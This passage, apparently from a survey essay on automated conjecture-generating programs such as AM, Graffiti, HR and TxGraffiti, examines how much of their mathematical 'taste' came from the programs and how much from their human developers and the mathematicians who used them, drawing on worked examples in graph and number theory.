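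In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1983) explained AM's success by its use of Lisp. AM represented its concepts as short Lisp definitions and made new ones by changing the old ones slightly. Lisp is close enough to elementary mathematics that these small changes tended to yield other meaningful concepts. For example, a Lisp test for whether two lists are equal can compare their first elements and then apply itself to the rest of each list. Deleting that comparison leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length, which is the idea behind counting.

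Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was meant to discover new rules of thumb as well as new concepts. In *EURISKO*, Lenat attributes AM's "ultimate failure" to its inability to find powerful new rules for the fields it entered. In the longer version of their paper, Lenat and Brown say they had expected that letting AM study rules of thumb as one more field would be straightforward, but it was much harder than they had realized. Their explanation of AM's success helps account for the difficulty. A rule of thumb takes much more code than equality does, so a small change is less likely to produce another sensible rule.

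This explanation gives some of the credit for AM's results to the form of its definitions, rather than to its rules or the person at the keyboard. Because of that form, many of the candidates made sense before any rule had judged them. Similarly, Wang's 1958 program produced a great many theorems partly because of the form of its statements. Lenat chose the language for AM's definitions, but he and Brown say they came to understand its importance only years later, so it is hard to call that choice an exercise of his taste.

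Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, says that very little later research built on AM and that its behaviour was difficult to replicate or extend. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. Wang read Lenat's thesis and could not see how anyone might build on such a "baffling foundation". Larson and Van Cleemput, who quote the remark, answer that Lenat designed AM to simulate how mathematicians make discoveries and that it should be judged by that standard.

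### The human steps in running Graffiti

It is harder to argue that people supplied the taste in Graffiti's case, because its conjectures were often new to the mathematicians who read them. According to DeLaVina, they had inspired about eighty papers by 2004, some by well-known mathematicians such as Erdős, Noga Alon and László Lovász. But Fajtlowicz made selections at nearly every stage.

Fajtlowicz chose the invariants that Graffiti used in its conjectures. In 1986 the program could compute about 60, but the conjectures in his first paper about it used 20 that he had selected, plus the constant 1. Colton and colleagues say that supplying interesting graph theory concepts was perhaps the user's biggest role in Graffiti. His choices shaped the published list of conjectures, *Written on the Wall*. Conjectures 73 to 90 concern the coordinates of a graph, a concept he had added. Conjectures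 43 to 62 are about regular graphs, in which every vertex has the same number of edges, because he had directed the program towards that class.

Fajtlowicz also chose the graphs. A separate program, Algernon, built the table of graphs and invariants, and most versions of it had a long list of graphs, each with a switch to include it or leave it out. Fajtlowicz would run Graffiti, examine some of its conjectures, add any counterexamples he found to the table and run Graffiti again. After a few rounds he announced some of the remaining conjectures.

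These reruns could remove more conjectures than the counterexamples had directly refuted. In one of DeLaVina's tests on triangle-free graphs, the program reported 132 conjectures. She found nine graphs that refuted at least 13 of them, and when she added the nine and reran the program, it reported 94. She thinks this is because the program tends to produce groups of similar conjectures, so one graph can refute several. A few well-chosen examples can therefore remove many conjectures, but finding these examples did not depend on knowing which conjectures were interesting.

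Fajtlowicz also pruned the list by hand. He left out conjectures he could prove easily. When a new conjecture made an older one redundant, he moved the older one to a separate database and restored it if somebody disproved the new one. The Dalmatian version of Graffiti later handled redundant conjectures automatically. Fajtlowicz also experimented with a procedure called Autograph, which looked for counterexamples by adding and removing edges in a starting graph. Some of the human work was therefore routine, and listing everything Fajtlowicz did overstates how much taste he supplied.

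Fajtlowicz's decisions about what to announce are harder to dismiss as evidence. He announced his first 18 conjectures at a combinatorics conference in 1986, and he sent promising ones to graph theorists who might be interested. He announced so few partly because he wanted to avoid trivial conjectures, as an expert protecting his readers' time would. But he also admitted that he could not estimate the conjectures' value, which makes his choices weak evidence that he supplied the taste. On that reading, much of the judgement came later, from the graph theorists who decided which conjectures to work on.

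Fajtlowicz did, however, notice things that the program's rules could not capture. One of the five conjectures he marked for DeLaVina was that the diameter of a graph is at most its independence number plus its radius. He commented that this was true, because the diameter is never more than twice the radius, but that "the case of equality is of interest". Since the radius is also known to be at most the independence number, the inequality follows from known results, and a filter for trivial statements ought to remove it. Fajtlowicz kept it because he wanted to know about the graphs for which the two sides are equal. A conjecture's touch number is the number of such graphs in the table, but it does not show whether they are worth studying.

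Nobody compared the five conjectures he marked with the 87 he passed over. The exercise shows that he had preferences and could apply them quickly, but not that they were good predictors of which conjectures would matter.

### Questions that mathematicians already had

Larson and Van Cleemput attribute the success of such programs to the purposes people designed them for. They say scientific discovery comes from work on specific questions, and they know of no exception. Even Fleming, whose discovery of penicillin is famous as an accident, had been investigating antibacterial agents. On their account, Graffiti contributed to mathematics because it conjectured bounds on quantities that mathematicians already wanted to bound. They give the same kind of explanation for AutoGraphiX, which helps identify graphs with extreme values of an invariant, and for the theorem prover that settled the Robbins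 conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996. Many of the less successful programs, they say, had no specific problem to address.

Larson and Van Cleemput also argue that a conjecture can be surprising without being useful. To show what goes wrong when a program aims at interest or surprise, they use one of the HR number theorems that Colton and colleagues call interesting. The theorem links a prime sum of divisors to a prime number of divisors, and they say it will not advance existing research unless somebody already wants to know when these quantities are prime.

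This explanation fits the fact that Graffiti's geometry conjectures started no research. If it is right, the most important act of taste comes before the run, when somebody chooses the target. But successful programs differ from the others in more than their targets. Colton and colleagues point out that, of the five programs they surveyed, only Graffiti was developed and used by mathematicians, while the others were artificial intelligence projects meant to model discovery. They also note that many graph invariants take a lot of computing, so almost any bound on them is useful. Fajtlowicz could have succeeded because of his targets, his knowledge of graph theory or his contacts, and a comparison of five programs can't separate these causes.

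Larson and Van Cleemput's criterion also has trouble with questions that become interesting only once someone asks them. They contrast papers on existing problems with papers that try to explain a curious observation, and their example of such an observation is that small whole numbers seem to be sums of two primes. That is close to Goldbach's conjecture, one of their targets. They could reply that people were interested in prime numbers long before Goldbach, and they say something similar about the proof that there are infinitely many primes. But people were also interested in divisors long before HR, so if general interest in a subject is enough, HR's theorem about divisors also meets the criterion.

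### Whether expertise is needed

Larson and Van Cleemput hold that the developer of a conjecturing program needs no expertise in the field. They also claim that programs succeed by answering questions mathematicians already have, which seems to require someone who knows those questions. Both claims can hold if the developer can look the questions up. For their matrix experiment, they took some invariants from Sage and others from a reference book, and asked for bounds on the determinant because the literature already contained some. They presumed that new bounds might interest matrix theorists, but did not claim to know that matrix theorists wanted more.

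Looking up an open question is easier than knowing how much it matters. Larson and Van Cleemput themselves say that making a scientific discovery requires knowing which open questions are the most central. They compare a fast method for computing the independence number of any graph with the discovery of an odd perfect number. The fast method would have enormous consequences, because it would also give a fast method for a large class of other hard problems. An odd perfect number would settle a question that goes back at least to Euclid, but would have far fewer consequences. A textbook would list both questions, but somebody has to understand how each is connected to the rest of mathematics to see the difference.

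Their own runs also drew on experts after the program had finished. One target was the domination number of a graph, the size of the smallest set of vertices such that every other vertex is next to a member of the set. Neither of them is an expert on domination. One run gave three upper bounds. They knew that two were true, and Ryan Pepper refuted the third with a graph of 24 vertices. They added his graph, and the next run gave 14 conjectures. Stephen Hedetniemi, who co-wrote the standard book on domination, refuted four of these with a single graph of 201 vertices. The automatic search for counterexamples checked all graphs up to a certain small size, so it could not have reached one that large.

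In a separate experiment on the independence number, Larson's specialty, he and his coauthor reported only the conjectures that had attracted him because they were simple or related to known bounds. They say that the same investigation could have been done without expert knowledge if a program could find the counterexamples. That may be true of refuting conjectures, but Larson also chose which ones to report. Their claim about expertise therefore holds better for writing a conjecturing program than for getting good conjectures from it.

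### What would defeat the case

To be testable, the claim that people supplied the taste has to mean that people must keep supplying it, for each new field or each new run, because rules written for one do not work well enough in the next. Lenat and Fajtlowicz wrote their programs' rules, so in one sense everything the rules select reflects human taste. But if that were enough, no program written by people could count as having taste, whatever it produced. AM's decline as it moved away from its starting concepts supports the testable claim. The Dalmatian heuristic counts against it, at least for filtering conjectures, since Larson and Van Cleemput used the heuristic unchanged in several fields.

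The case that people supplied the taste also requires that their choices affect the quality of the conjectures. It would fail if a program did about as well when someone with no feel for the field picked the invariants, examples and target as when an expert did. Lenat's run without Equality suggests that such choices do matter, but it was one test, on a program that made no new mathematics on its own.

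The case also requires that those choices take judgement. If anyone can find a good target by paging through a reference book, people are supplying information rather than taste, and a program that could use the book would not need them. Likewise, an expert's final selection has to predict which conjectures other mathematicians later work on better than a simple ranking of the survivors, such as one by touch number. Neither Fajtlowicz's five choices nor Larson's shortlist was compared with such a ranking.

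## The case that program and mathematician divided the work

Taste may consist of several abilities, such as choosing a quantity worth bounding, noticing a relation that nobody has written down, telling a strong bound from a weak one, and knowing whether anyone will care. A program may have some of these abilities without the others. On this view, the programs did part of the work that needs taste, and mathematicians did the rest.

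The best evidence that program and mathematician divided the work comes from Randy Davila, who has run TxGraffiti since 2016. *In Reverie Together* (Davila, Brimkov and Pepper, 2025), which looks back on ten years of the program, calls human insight "the driving force". It also reports Davila's belief that the whole cycle of conjecture, evaluation, proof and refutation can, and eventually should, run without people, so he doesn't expect this division of labour to last.

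### How TxGraffiti finds a bound

TxGraffiti works from a table with one row for each of a few hundred graphs. Some columns hold numerical invariants, and others hold yes-or-no properties such as "regular". The user picks a target, and the program takes every other numerical column in turn as a predictor and every property in turn as a condition. For each combination it fits a straight line. Let αᵢ be the target and xᵢ the predictor for graph i. To find an upper bound α ≤ mx + b, the program chooses m and b to

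minimize Σ (mxᵢ + b − αᵢ), subject to αᵢ ≤ mxᵢ + b for every i,

where i runs over the stored graphs that meet the condition. The constraints keep the line on or above every point, and the sum is the total gap between the bound and the true values. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly. For a lower bound, the line has to stay on or below the points.

Davila illustrates the method with a table of nine small graphs, four of them regular. The table includes the independence number α and the matching number μ, which is the largest number of edges no two of which share a vertex. For the four regular graphs, the pairs (μ, α) are (1, 1), (2, 2), (2, 1) and (4, 4). The line with the smallest total gap is α = μ, which passes through three of the points, giving a touch number of 3, and misses the other by 1. The program therefore outputs the conjecture that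 α ≤ μ in every regular graph.

Without the condition that the graphs are regular, the fit to all nine graphs is useless. Several lines tie for the smallest gap, including α ≤ 4 and α ≤ μ + 2, and a star with five outer vertices refutes both. The result depends heavily on the property "regular", and a person put that column in the table.

Graffiti built formulas and then tested them. Davila fixed the form of the formula in advance and left the program to find the numbers, so every bound it returns already holds for the stored graphs. The program then sorts the bounds by touch number, the number of stored graphs for which a bound is exact. Going through them in that order, it keeps a bound only if it is exact for some graph that no earlier bound matches exactly, or if it is exact for the same graphs as a bound already kept. It also removes a bound for a narrow class, such as cubic graphs,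 where every vertex has three edges, if the same bound appears for a wider class. Finally, it removes known results, using a list that people have to maintain.

Davila also built some of his own preferences into the program. The software can combine several predictors, but the website uses one by default because experts found many of the longer formulas less useful. A longer formula may fit the data better, but it is harder to explain and less likely to suggest a proof. He tried thousands of graphs instead of hundreds and saw little or no improvement in the conjectures, so he kept choosing graphs for the conjectures they could rule out.

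### From output to theorem

Davila and colleagues list nine TxGraffiti conjectures that became theorems, two of them in papers that were still under review. The conjecture about independence and matching has the best-documented history, which Davila (2024) describes in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning generated conjectures with TxGraffiti*.

The program originally conjectured that α ≤ μ in every connected cubic graph. Davila didn't share the conjecture for many months because both quantities are among the oldest in graph theory, and he assumed that the result was well known. When he showed it to collaborators, they found that it was new and true. Caro, Davila and Pepper then proved it for every regular graph that has edges.

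The proof is short. Let X be a largest independent set in a graph where every vertex has r edges. No edge joins two members of X, so all r edges of each member lead to vertices outside X. Each outside vertex has only r edges, so any k members of X have at least k outside neighbours between them. Hall's theorem, a standard result about pairing, then gives every member of X a different partner, and these pairs form a matching as large as X. The three also proved that in any connected graph with at least two vertices, the smallest degree times α is at most the largest degree times μ. The regular case follows immediately. The bound is useful because there are fast methods for computing the matching number but no known fast method for the independence number.

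Afterwards, Davila added "regular" to the conditions TxGraffiti could use, and the program then conjectured the general statement. In later accounts, he credits TxGraffiti with the version for regular graphs, but people came up with that version first. The program's contribution was to connect the two quantities in cubic graphs.

The worst decision in this case was Davila's expert judgment that the conjecture was too simple to be new. A literature search might have saved him months. But his collaborators checked the conjecture and also saw that the argument did not depend on the number three.

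In another case, a mathematician's choice of which graphs to study led to a stronger conjecture about zero forcing. Zero forcing starts with some of a graph's vertices coloured blue, and whenever a blue vertex has exactly one neighbour that isn't blue, that neighbour turns blue. The zero forcing number Z is the smallest number of starting vertices that eventually turns the whole graph blue. TxGraffiti had conjectured that Z is at most twice the domination number γ in connected cubic graphs other than the complete graph on four vertices, and mathematicians had proved it. Davila then chose to look at cubic graphs that are also claw-free, meaning that no vertex has three neighbours with no edges among them. For this class the program produced a stronger conjecture, which Davila reports in *Another conjecture of TxGraffiti concerning zero forcing and domination in graphs* (2024) and later stated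 as Z ≤ γ + 2.

### What Optimist automated

Davila's next program, Optimist, was meant to need less help. It uses two predictors at a time and adds a yes-or-no variable to the optimization for each graph, to record whether the bound is exact there (Davila 2024, *The Optimist*). It can then maximize the touch number directly, whereas TxGraffiti minimizes the total gap and counts exact cases afterwards. Optimist also stores its graphs and a list of known theorems, and it revises its conjectures when someone adds to either.

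Davila tested the program on the independence number, starting with only three graphs: a single edge, a triangle and a path of three vertices. It produced nearly 60 conjectures. One was that the independence number equals the number of vertices minus the smallest degree, which is true of all three graphs. But for a path of six vertices, the formula gives 5 and the true value is 3. Davila added that path, and the program revised its list. By the time he had added nine such counterexamples, the program had produced six results that he recognised as known, including that the independence number of a regular graph is at most its matching number.

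Davila calls these "learned theorems", but Optimist proved none of them. He identified them as known and told the program to store them. He also supplied the target, the invariants, the starting graphs and all nine counterexamples. By then the properties he gave Optimist included "regular", a condition that TxGraffiti had lacked when it first made the cubic conjecture. Optimist took over the routine work between counterexamples.

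Davila planned a second program, Pessimist, to find counterexamples. TxGraffiti's documentation describes it as an agent that searches for them by reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. He also suggested using language models to check the literature, which he thought could make human intervention unnecessary. His plan gave the two programs no way to choose their own target.

### What followed in 2025 and 2026

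Searching for counterexamples has become much more automatic. One of the four open problems that Davila and colleagues presented in 2025 was a 2017 conjecture by TxGraffiti. It states that Z ≤ α + 1, where Z is the zero forcing number and α the independence number, in every connected graph whose vertices have at most three edges each, except the complete graph on four vertices. Mathematicians had put real effort into the problem, including Schuerger, Warnberg and Young in *Zero Forcing and Vertex Independence Number on Cubic and Subcubic Graphs* (2024). Fischer's *A counterexample to the zero forcing versus independence conjecture* (July 2026) refuted it with a 24-vertex graph that has α = 9 and Z = 11. The paper also gave a cubic counterexample with 36 vertices, which mattered because Davila and colleagues' formal version of the conjecture covered only cubic graphs.

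Fischer found both graphs with the help of Claude Opus 5, a language model that he directed, and ran the checking script himself. The script confirms that none of 17,712 candidate starting sets of ten or fewer vertices turns the smaller graph blue. Fischer and the model did the job Davila had planned for Pessimist, on a problem that people had picked.

*Graffiti3Loop*, by Hu, Douglas and colleagues including Davila, presents a loop that generates conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and then tries to settle them. On a selected batch of 330 conjectures, three language models trained to write Lean proofs produced nothing acceptable without tools. Agents with tools and human guidance proved 17 conjectures and disproved 25, and computation found counterexamples to another 85, so at least a third of the batch was false.

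Machines now also help choose the quantities. In the workflow that Davila describes in *Graffiti3*, a 2026 preprint, a language model proposes new quantities derived from those already in the table, and the program checks and selects the resulting conjectures. Two conjectures from this workflow now have proofs. They characterize the squarefree integers, which are those not divisible by any square larger than 1.

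A program can automate the choice of target by trying every one. *AutoGraphForge* (Pastorek, 2026) built on TxGraffiti and Graffiti3 and used all 45 numerical invariants in its table as targets. Pastorek tested the resulting conjectures on 348,207 graphs and checked them against a list of 559 known relations. In a baseline run, 1,249 of 3,959 candidates were false, and ready-made or randomly generated graphs exposed all but six of these. The search algorithms he added to find harder counterexamples therefore contributed very little, though he hadn't tuned them. Many of the refutations came from collections of unusual graphs that mathematicians had built up over the years.

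The main run left 6,522 conjectures, and Pastorek looked through the 100 with the highest touch numbers. His software classed 49 as known results and three as redundant or as having an unnecessary condition. It labelled the other 48 "promising", which meant only that nobody knew them to be trivial or false. He proved two conjectures from the full list by hand and says that neither is a deep new theorem. The final pick was harder because he had no target to choose.

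*Inequality Ranking and Inference System (IRIS)* (Eddy, Davila and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating that pick too, using a score that combines a bound's sharpness, diversity, difficulty and novelty. The score is more elaborate than older measures of interestingness, but it raises the same question of whether mathematicians will value the conjectures it ranks highly.

### Who made each decision

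The table covers the five programs with the most evidence about who did what. "Program" means that rules already in the program's code settled the matter, "person" means that somebody settled it for a particular run or topic, and "both" means that each settled part of it. The Graffiti column describes the version that used the Dalmatian heuristic.

| Decision | AM | Graffiti | HR | Larson and Van Cleemput's program | TxGraffiti | Evidence |
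|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | both | person | person | person | person | Lenat gave AM sets and lists, and it went on to arithmetic. |
| Quantities | both | person | both | person | person | HR builds new concepts from a user's; Fajtlowicz picked Graffiti's invariants. |
| Examples | program | person | both | both | person | AM found examples of its concepts; Davila collected TxGraffiti's graphs over several years. |
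| Target | both | person | both | person | person | HR builds on its highest-scoring concept unless a user sets a goal; TxGraffiti needs a target. |
| Generation of candidates | program | program | program | both | program | Larson and Van Cleemput chose the operations for their run on prime numbers. |
| Filter | both | program | both | program | program | Users set HR's weights; the Dalmatian heuristic needs nothing from them during a run. |
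| Final pick | person | person | person | person | person | Lenat, Fajtlowicz, Colton, Larson and Davila each chose which results to report. |

Some of these marks are debatable. For example, Davila chose the straight-line form of TxGraffiti's bounds, but the table marks this choice as the program's because he made it once for all topics.

Graffiti and TxGraffiti made only two of the seven decisions themselves, yet they led to far more published theorems than AM and HR, the two programs with the most control over their own work. Fajtlowicz and Davila also contributed their own expertise and contacts, so this doesn't show that programs do better when they decide less. But nothing in this record suggests that a program needs control of the whole process to contribute something new.

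### Did the programs get only the easy decisions?

Critics can argue that the mathematicians left only arithmetic to the programs. In Davila's nine-graph example, fitting a line to four points produces the conjecture about regular graphs, and a student could do that with a ruler. TxGraffiti also tries every predictor with every condition, so comparing the matching number with the independence number requires no judgment that the comparison is worthwhile.

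The trouble with this objection is that people can fail to take a step that is easy to carry out. Graph theorists had studied both quantities for decades, and the proof needs only a standard theorem, yet Davila's collaborators found no record of the result. If the missing step had been easy for people, a graph theorist would probably have taken it. But some may have noticed the inequality and thought it not worth writing down, as Davila nearly did.

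The objection is stronger against the claim that the program selected this conjecture. TxGraffiti ranks its output, but Davila's account doesn't include this conjecture's rank or the other conjectures produced with it. The history establishes that the program found the relation, but Davila's collaborators recognised that it was worth proving.

### Researchers inherit a setup too

Defenders of the programs can repeat the reply made on Simon's behalf, that researchers inherit their setup too. Caro, Davila and Pepper didn't invent independent sets, matchings or regular graphs, and they used someone else's theorem in their proof, but the result is still considered theirs. If a program couldn't have taste because it inherited its setup, then these mathematicians couldn't have taste either.

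This seems right, and it rules out the argument that TxGraffiti had no taste because Davila gave it a table. But people also change the concepts they inherit, and some of the quantities TxGraffiti uses came from people who had found the existing ones inadequate. Its oldest open conjecture, from 2016, is that a graph's independence number is at least the sum of its annihilation number and its residue, divided by its largest degree. Pepper introduced the annihilation number and Fajtlowicz the residue, and each is computed from the graph's list of degrees. Another conjecture, from 2023, uses the harmonic index, which Fajtlowicz introduced in 1987 through his work with Graffiti.

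In the case of regular graphs, TxGraffiti's results gave a reason to revise its setup, but a person had to make the revision. The program could find the best line for cubic graphs but could not test whether "cubic" was the right condition, and it made the general conjecture only after Davila had added the word "regular". This counts against TxGraffiti but not against programs in general, since HR and AM could extend their own vocabularies and Graffiti3 gets proposals from a language model.

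### A settled division or a stage

People still make certain decisions, but that doesn't show that the division of labour is stable. To show that, someone would have to hand one of those decisions to a program, keep the rest of the process the same, and find that mathematicians who didn't know who had made the decision judged the results to be worse when the program made it. The gap would also have to remain as programs improved, for some reason that more computing power or a larger table could not remove.

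One possible reason is Larson and Van Cleemput's view that the only way to learn the value of mathematical research is to ask the people who do and use it. If they are right, mathematicians will always be needed as judges. But a program could still ask them, or study what they have already worked on, and make the final choice itself. People would then be needed to show what they want from mathematics, but perhaps not for their skill in choosing problems.

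So far, work has mostly shifted from mathematicians to programs. Fajtlowicz once removed redundant conjectures by hand, and the Dalmatian heuristic automated that step. Since 2024, programs have taken on more of the search for counterexamples and some of the invention of new quantities. Some work has also shifted back to people. Fajtlowicz let Graffiti define its own classes of graphs in 1990, then gave up the procedure, and people still chose the conditions in TxGraffiti decades later. That could be because the task needs human judgement, or because nobody has made a serious second attempt.

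Davila and colleagues expect the movement to continue. They imagine a group of AI agents in which one proposes conjectures, another tries to prove them and a third looks for counterexamples. None of the three chooses which quantity to study, so somebody would still have to make that choice even if the system worked as they describe.

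## What happens when the quantities, examples or targets are changed

Changing the rest of a program's setup while keeping its filter helps show whether the quality of its conjectures comes mainly from the filter or from the people who choose the setup. Quality should stay about the same in the first case and vary with people's choices in the second. Larson and Van Cleemput's runs are the best evidence on this, because they kept the same filter, the Dalmatian heuristic, and changed nearly everything else. But Larson and Van Cleemput were not trying to run a controlled comparison, and they often changed several things at once.

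### One more number

Given the numbers 5 and 16, the program accepted "distinct prime factors plus divisors" as a lower bound on π(x), which is false at 6. Adding 6 and changing nothing else leaves only one of the nine candidates, "distinct prime factors". This bound gives 1, 2 and 1 for 5, 6 and 16, where the true values are 3, 3 and 6.

When the program later adds 1 to its quantities, it reaches "the number of distinct prime factors plus 1", which is exact at 6 and replaces the plain count. One extra example has led the program from a false conjecture to a small theorem, since the new bound holds for every whole number x from 3 upwards. It holds because x − 1 always has a prime factor that does not divide x.

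Not every example would have done this. The false bound fails for only eleven whole numbers, the largest of which is 30. If somebody had added 7 or 100 instead, the bound would have survived the same nine candidates. A person might prefer to keep it with the condition that x is greater than 30. The truth test cannot add such a condition, and it discards a bound whether it has one counterexample or a thousand.

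### Changing the quantities

For Goldbach's conjecture, the program looked for lower bounds on the number of ways to write an even number x as a sum of two primes, counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 separately. It began with ten quantities and a single stored number, 4, and produced two bounds:

- 1 divided by the number of decimal digits of x
- the number of decimal digits of x, minus 1

Both hold for every even number that Larson and Van Cleemput tested, up to 1,000,000. The first restates Goldbach's conjecture, since a whole number that is at least some positive fraction must be at least 1. The second is only slightly stronger. It implies that there are at least six ways to write a million as a sum of two primes, and there are more than 10,000.

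To get different conjectures, the researchers removed the number of decimal digits and added six new quantities, including the largest prime factor of x. The second run produced five bounds. One is about 0.35 times the square root of φ(x), where φ(x) is how many numbers up to x share no factor with it. For x = 1,000,000, this bound gives at least 224 ways. Another, π(x) − φ(x), is positive only for a handful of numbers, none above 60.

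Four of the five bounds use only quantities that the program had in the first run, so most of the change came from removing a quantity. The program stores a new number only when it finds a counterexample, and it found none to the bound based on decimal digits, so the first run stopped. This supports the view that the setup matters, since one unhelpful quantity had kept the same filter from selecting better bounds. But the fix took little judgement, because a program could remove whichever quantity ended a run early and start again.

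The same remedy worked less well for the domination number. The first run ended with four graphs and one conjecture, that the domination number is at most the matching number. This bound is exact for all four graphs, but it is a known and fairly easy result. After Larson and Van Cleemput removed the matching number, the program gave two bounds they already knew to be true and a third, that the domination number is at most the residue plus 1, which Pepper refuted.

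Adding quantities can also make a filter let through many more conjectures. When DeLaVina ran Graffiti's older rules on triangle-free graphs with 19 invariants, the program reported three conjectures, one trivial and two false. With 117 invariants and only one more graph, it reported 132. In both runs the rules removed most of the candidates, but the remaining conjectures were not good.

### Changing the examples

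Larson and Van Cleemput's matrix runs show most clearly how a poor choice of examples can mislead the filter. The stored objects were 2×2 symmetric matrices (unchanged when rows and columns are swapped) with whole-number entries from −10 to 10. The program had 17 quantities and looked for bounds on the determinant, a number that determines whether the matrix has an inverse.

The first upper bound on its list was the permanent, which adds all the products that the determinant adds or subtracts. For a 2×2 symmetric matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b elsewhere, the determinant is ac − b² and the permanent is ac + b², so the bound always holds. It can fail for larger matrices, such as the one with rows (−1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which has determinant 1 and permanent −1.

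Other researchers quickly found three-by-three counterexamples to many of the matrix conjectures. In another run, the program conjectured that the absolute value of the determinant is at least the smallest eigenvalue. This is true for two-by-two symmetric matrices of whole numbers, but it fails for the two-by-two matrix with ½ in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, which has determinant ¼ and smallest eigenvalue ½.

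The filter worked as designed in these runs, but the conjectures were still poor. However, choosing better matrices would not have taken much taste. Larson and Van Cleemput chose small matrices because a computer could list them all, and they expected larger ones with a wider range of entries to give better conjectures.

Pepper and Hedetniemi supplied the new examples in the domination runs. Hedetniemi's large graph refuted four bounds, which gave 7, 16, 9 and 8 where the true value is 100. With his counterexamples added, the program produced nine bounds, and Larson and Van Cleemput described all but the first as open.

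That was too generous. Hedetniemi had already called the second bound, the number of edges minus 1, trivially true for graphs with at least three vertices. The fifth, the number of vertices minus the largest degree, has a one-line proof: for any vertex of largest degree, all the vertices except its neighbours form a dominating set.

One tree with 37 vertices refutes four more conjectures. Its root has four children, each of them has four children, and each of those 16 vertices has one leaf attached. The tree's domination number is 17, because a dominating set must contain each leaf or its neighbour, plus one more vertex to dominate the root.

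| Bound reported as open | Value for the tree | Domination number |
|---|---|---|
| twice the largest degree, plus 2 | 12 | 17 |
| diameter plus largest degree, minus 1 | 10 | 17 |
| the larger of the residue and the diameter plus 1 | 15 | 17 |
| the larger of the largest degree and twice the diameter minus the smallest degree | 11 | 17 |

At most two of the nine bounds were therefore open questions. Experts' examples had improved the list, but nobody had added a tree like this one. The stored examples limit how strict the filter can be. Programs have since taken over more of the work of finding counterexamples, but that is a different skill from knowing which conjectures are worth having.

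DeLaVina describes an earlier experiment that replaced the whole set of examples. In 1991 she and Fajtlowicz built a set of graphs by applying standard operations to a few simple ones and ran Graffiti on it with the rule irin. They checked the conjectures against a second set, made up mostly of past counterexamples, then ran the program on that set and got about the same number of conjectures. The graphs that refuted the first batch were very special, such as the Petersen graph, a much-studied graph with ten vertices. She reports how many conjectures each set gave but not which batch was more interesting.

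### Adding known theorems

For the independence number, Larson and Van Cleemput followed Mazur's suggestion and stored four known lower bounds before the run. Their first set of examples consisted of "independence irreducible" graphs. These are the hard cases, and a computer can efficiently reduce the calculation for any graph to a calculation for one of them.

The researchers published four conjectures from this run. One was that a graph's independence number is at least the smaller of its girth minus 1 and its Cvetković bound. This surprised them because the Cvetković bound is an upper bound on the independence number, and here it was used in a lower bound. The conjecture held for every graph with up to ten vertices but failed for one with eleven. Another was that the independence number is at least twice the matching number minus twice the largest degree. It fails for the graph made of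 two seven-vertex rings joined by an edge, where the bound gives 8 and the true value is 6. They left the other two open. When they instead drew counterexamples from random graphs with 10 to 25 vertices, the program produced different conjectures, two of which resemble the radius bound.

Storing theorems guarantees that a conjecture goes beyond them for at least one graph, but the conjecture may still be false. It also makes the setup harder to separate from the filter, because a person supplies the theorems but they take effect through the significance test. Since anyone can look up the theorems, the improvement comes more from information than from taste, which supports the view that taste can be mechanized. But Larson chose which conjectures to print, so they are a poor sample of what the filter let through.

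### Changing the target

The first Goldbach run gave two conjectures. With the same ten quantities and upper bounds on π(x) as the target, the program gave 49 conjectures based on 49 stored numbers, all below 440. One bound appears twice in the printed list, which the significance test should prevent, so either the list or the program contains a mistake.

Larson and Van Cleemput used the Prime Number Theorem as a second filter on the 49 conjectures. They looked further at three because these resembled the theorem, which states that π(x) is close to x divided by its natural logarithm when x is large. One of the three fails at 467, just past the largest stored number, while the other two hold for numbers up to 1,000,000.

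A filter based on people's knowledge of the field cut 71 conjectures about the gap between π(x) and Li(x) to three. It checked how much each bound would prove about the Riemann Hypothesis if it were true, but not whether it was true. One of the three remaining upper bounds on the gap is the number of binary digits of x minus the fourth root of its number of decimal digits. At x = 10,000 this bound is about 12.5, but the actual gap is about 16. The filter made the list short and relevant, but it let through a false bound that a computer could have caught.

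Changing the direction of a bound also mattered. The program conjectured three lower bounds on the domination number. Pepper pointed out that the first, the radius minus 1, fails for large rings. The other two, 1 divided by the average distance and 1 divided by the radius, are never more than 1 and so are trivially true. The program did not find a standard lower bound, the number of vertices divided by one more than the largest degree, although it had both quantities. It may have had too few stored graphs or too little time. It stops generating expressions after five seconds, so a faster computer can produce different conjectures from the same setup.

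Graffiti's geometry conjectures are the usual example of a filter that worked in one field and achieved nothing in another. Larson and Van Cleemput list one of them as a product of the Dalmatian heuristic, but DeLaVina credits them to the 1980s version of the program. Her account fits the dates better, since Graffiti was making geometry conjectures before Fajtlowicz developed the Dalmatian heuristic. The comparison with graph theory is still fair, because Graffiti's well-known bounds on the radius and average distance of graphs also came from the older rules.

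The explanation that nobody wanted bounds on those lengths is plausible, but the conjecture chosen to illustrate it is a standard fact of school geometry. It states that the line bisecting an angle of a triangle is never longer than the line from the same corner to the midpoint of the opposite side. The bisector meets the opposite side between the midpoint and the foot of the perpendicular, so it cannot be the longer of the two. The conjecture could not have led to research even if people had cared about bisectors.

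Mathematicians proved a later Graffiti conjecture about fullerenes, that the difference between the two largest eigenvalues is at most 1. Some evidence already linked that difference to the stability of the molecule. This fits the idea that conjectures do better when they target quantities already of interest, but Fajtlowicz had also changed Graffiti's filter by then.

### Studies that changed more than one part

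DeLaVina came closest to changing only the filter when she applied irin and then beagle to nearly the same table, but she judged the results herself, knowing which rule had produced them. She also ran Graffiti.pc, which uses the Dalmatian heuristic, with most of the same invariants and a similar set of about 200 graphs. After about 70 hours it had accepted 16 lower bounds on the bipartite number, and mathematicians have proved at least four of them. That looks much better than the older rules' output, but she had also added about 40,000 small graphs for testing, required every bound to be exact for at least ten graphs, and chosen the target because a colleague was interested in it.

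LaHue, Burr and colleagues (2026) varied the setup more carefully in *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* They hid each of 61 theorems from 12 papers and sorted the material leading up to it into six parts, such as definitions, objects and conditions. A language model then wrote 793 conjectures, some from all six parts, some from five and some from only one. A second language model scored how closely each conjecture matched the hidden theorem. The average score with all six parts was 0.607 out of 1. Leaving out any one part made little difference. The largest drop, 0.087, came from removing the conditions, and it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Conjectures written from the objects alone averaged 0.457, the highest score for any single part.

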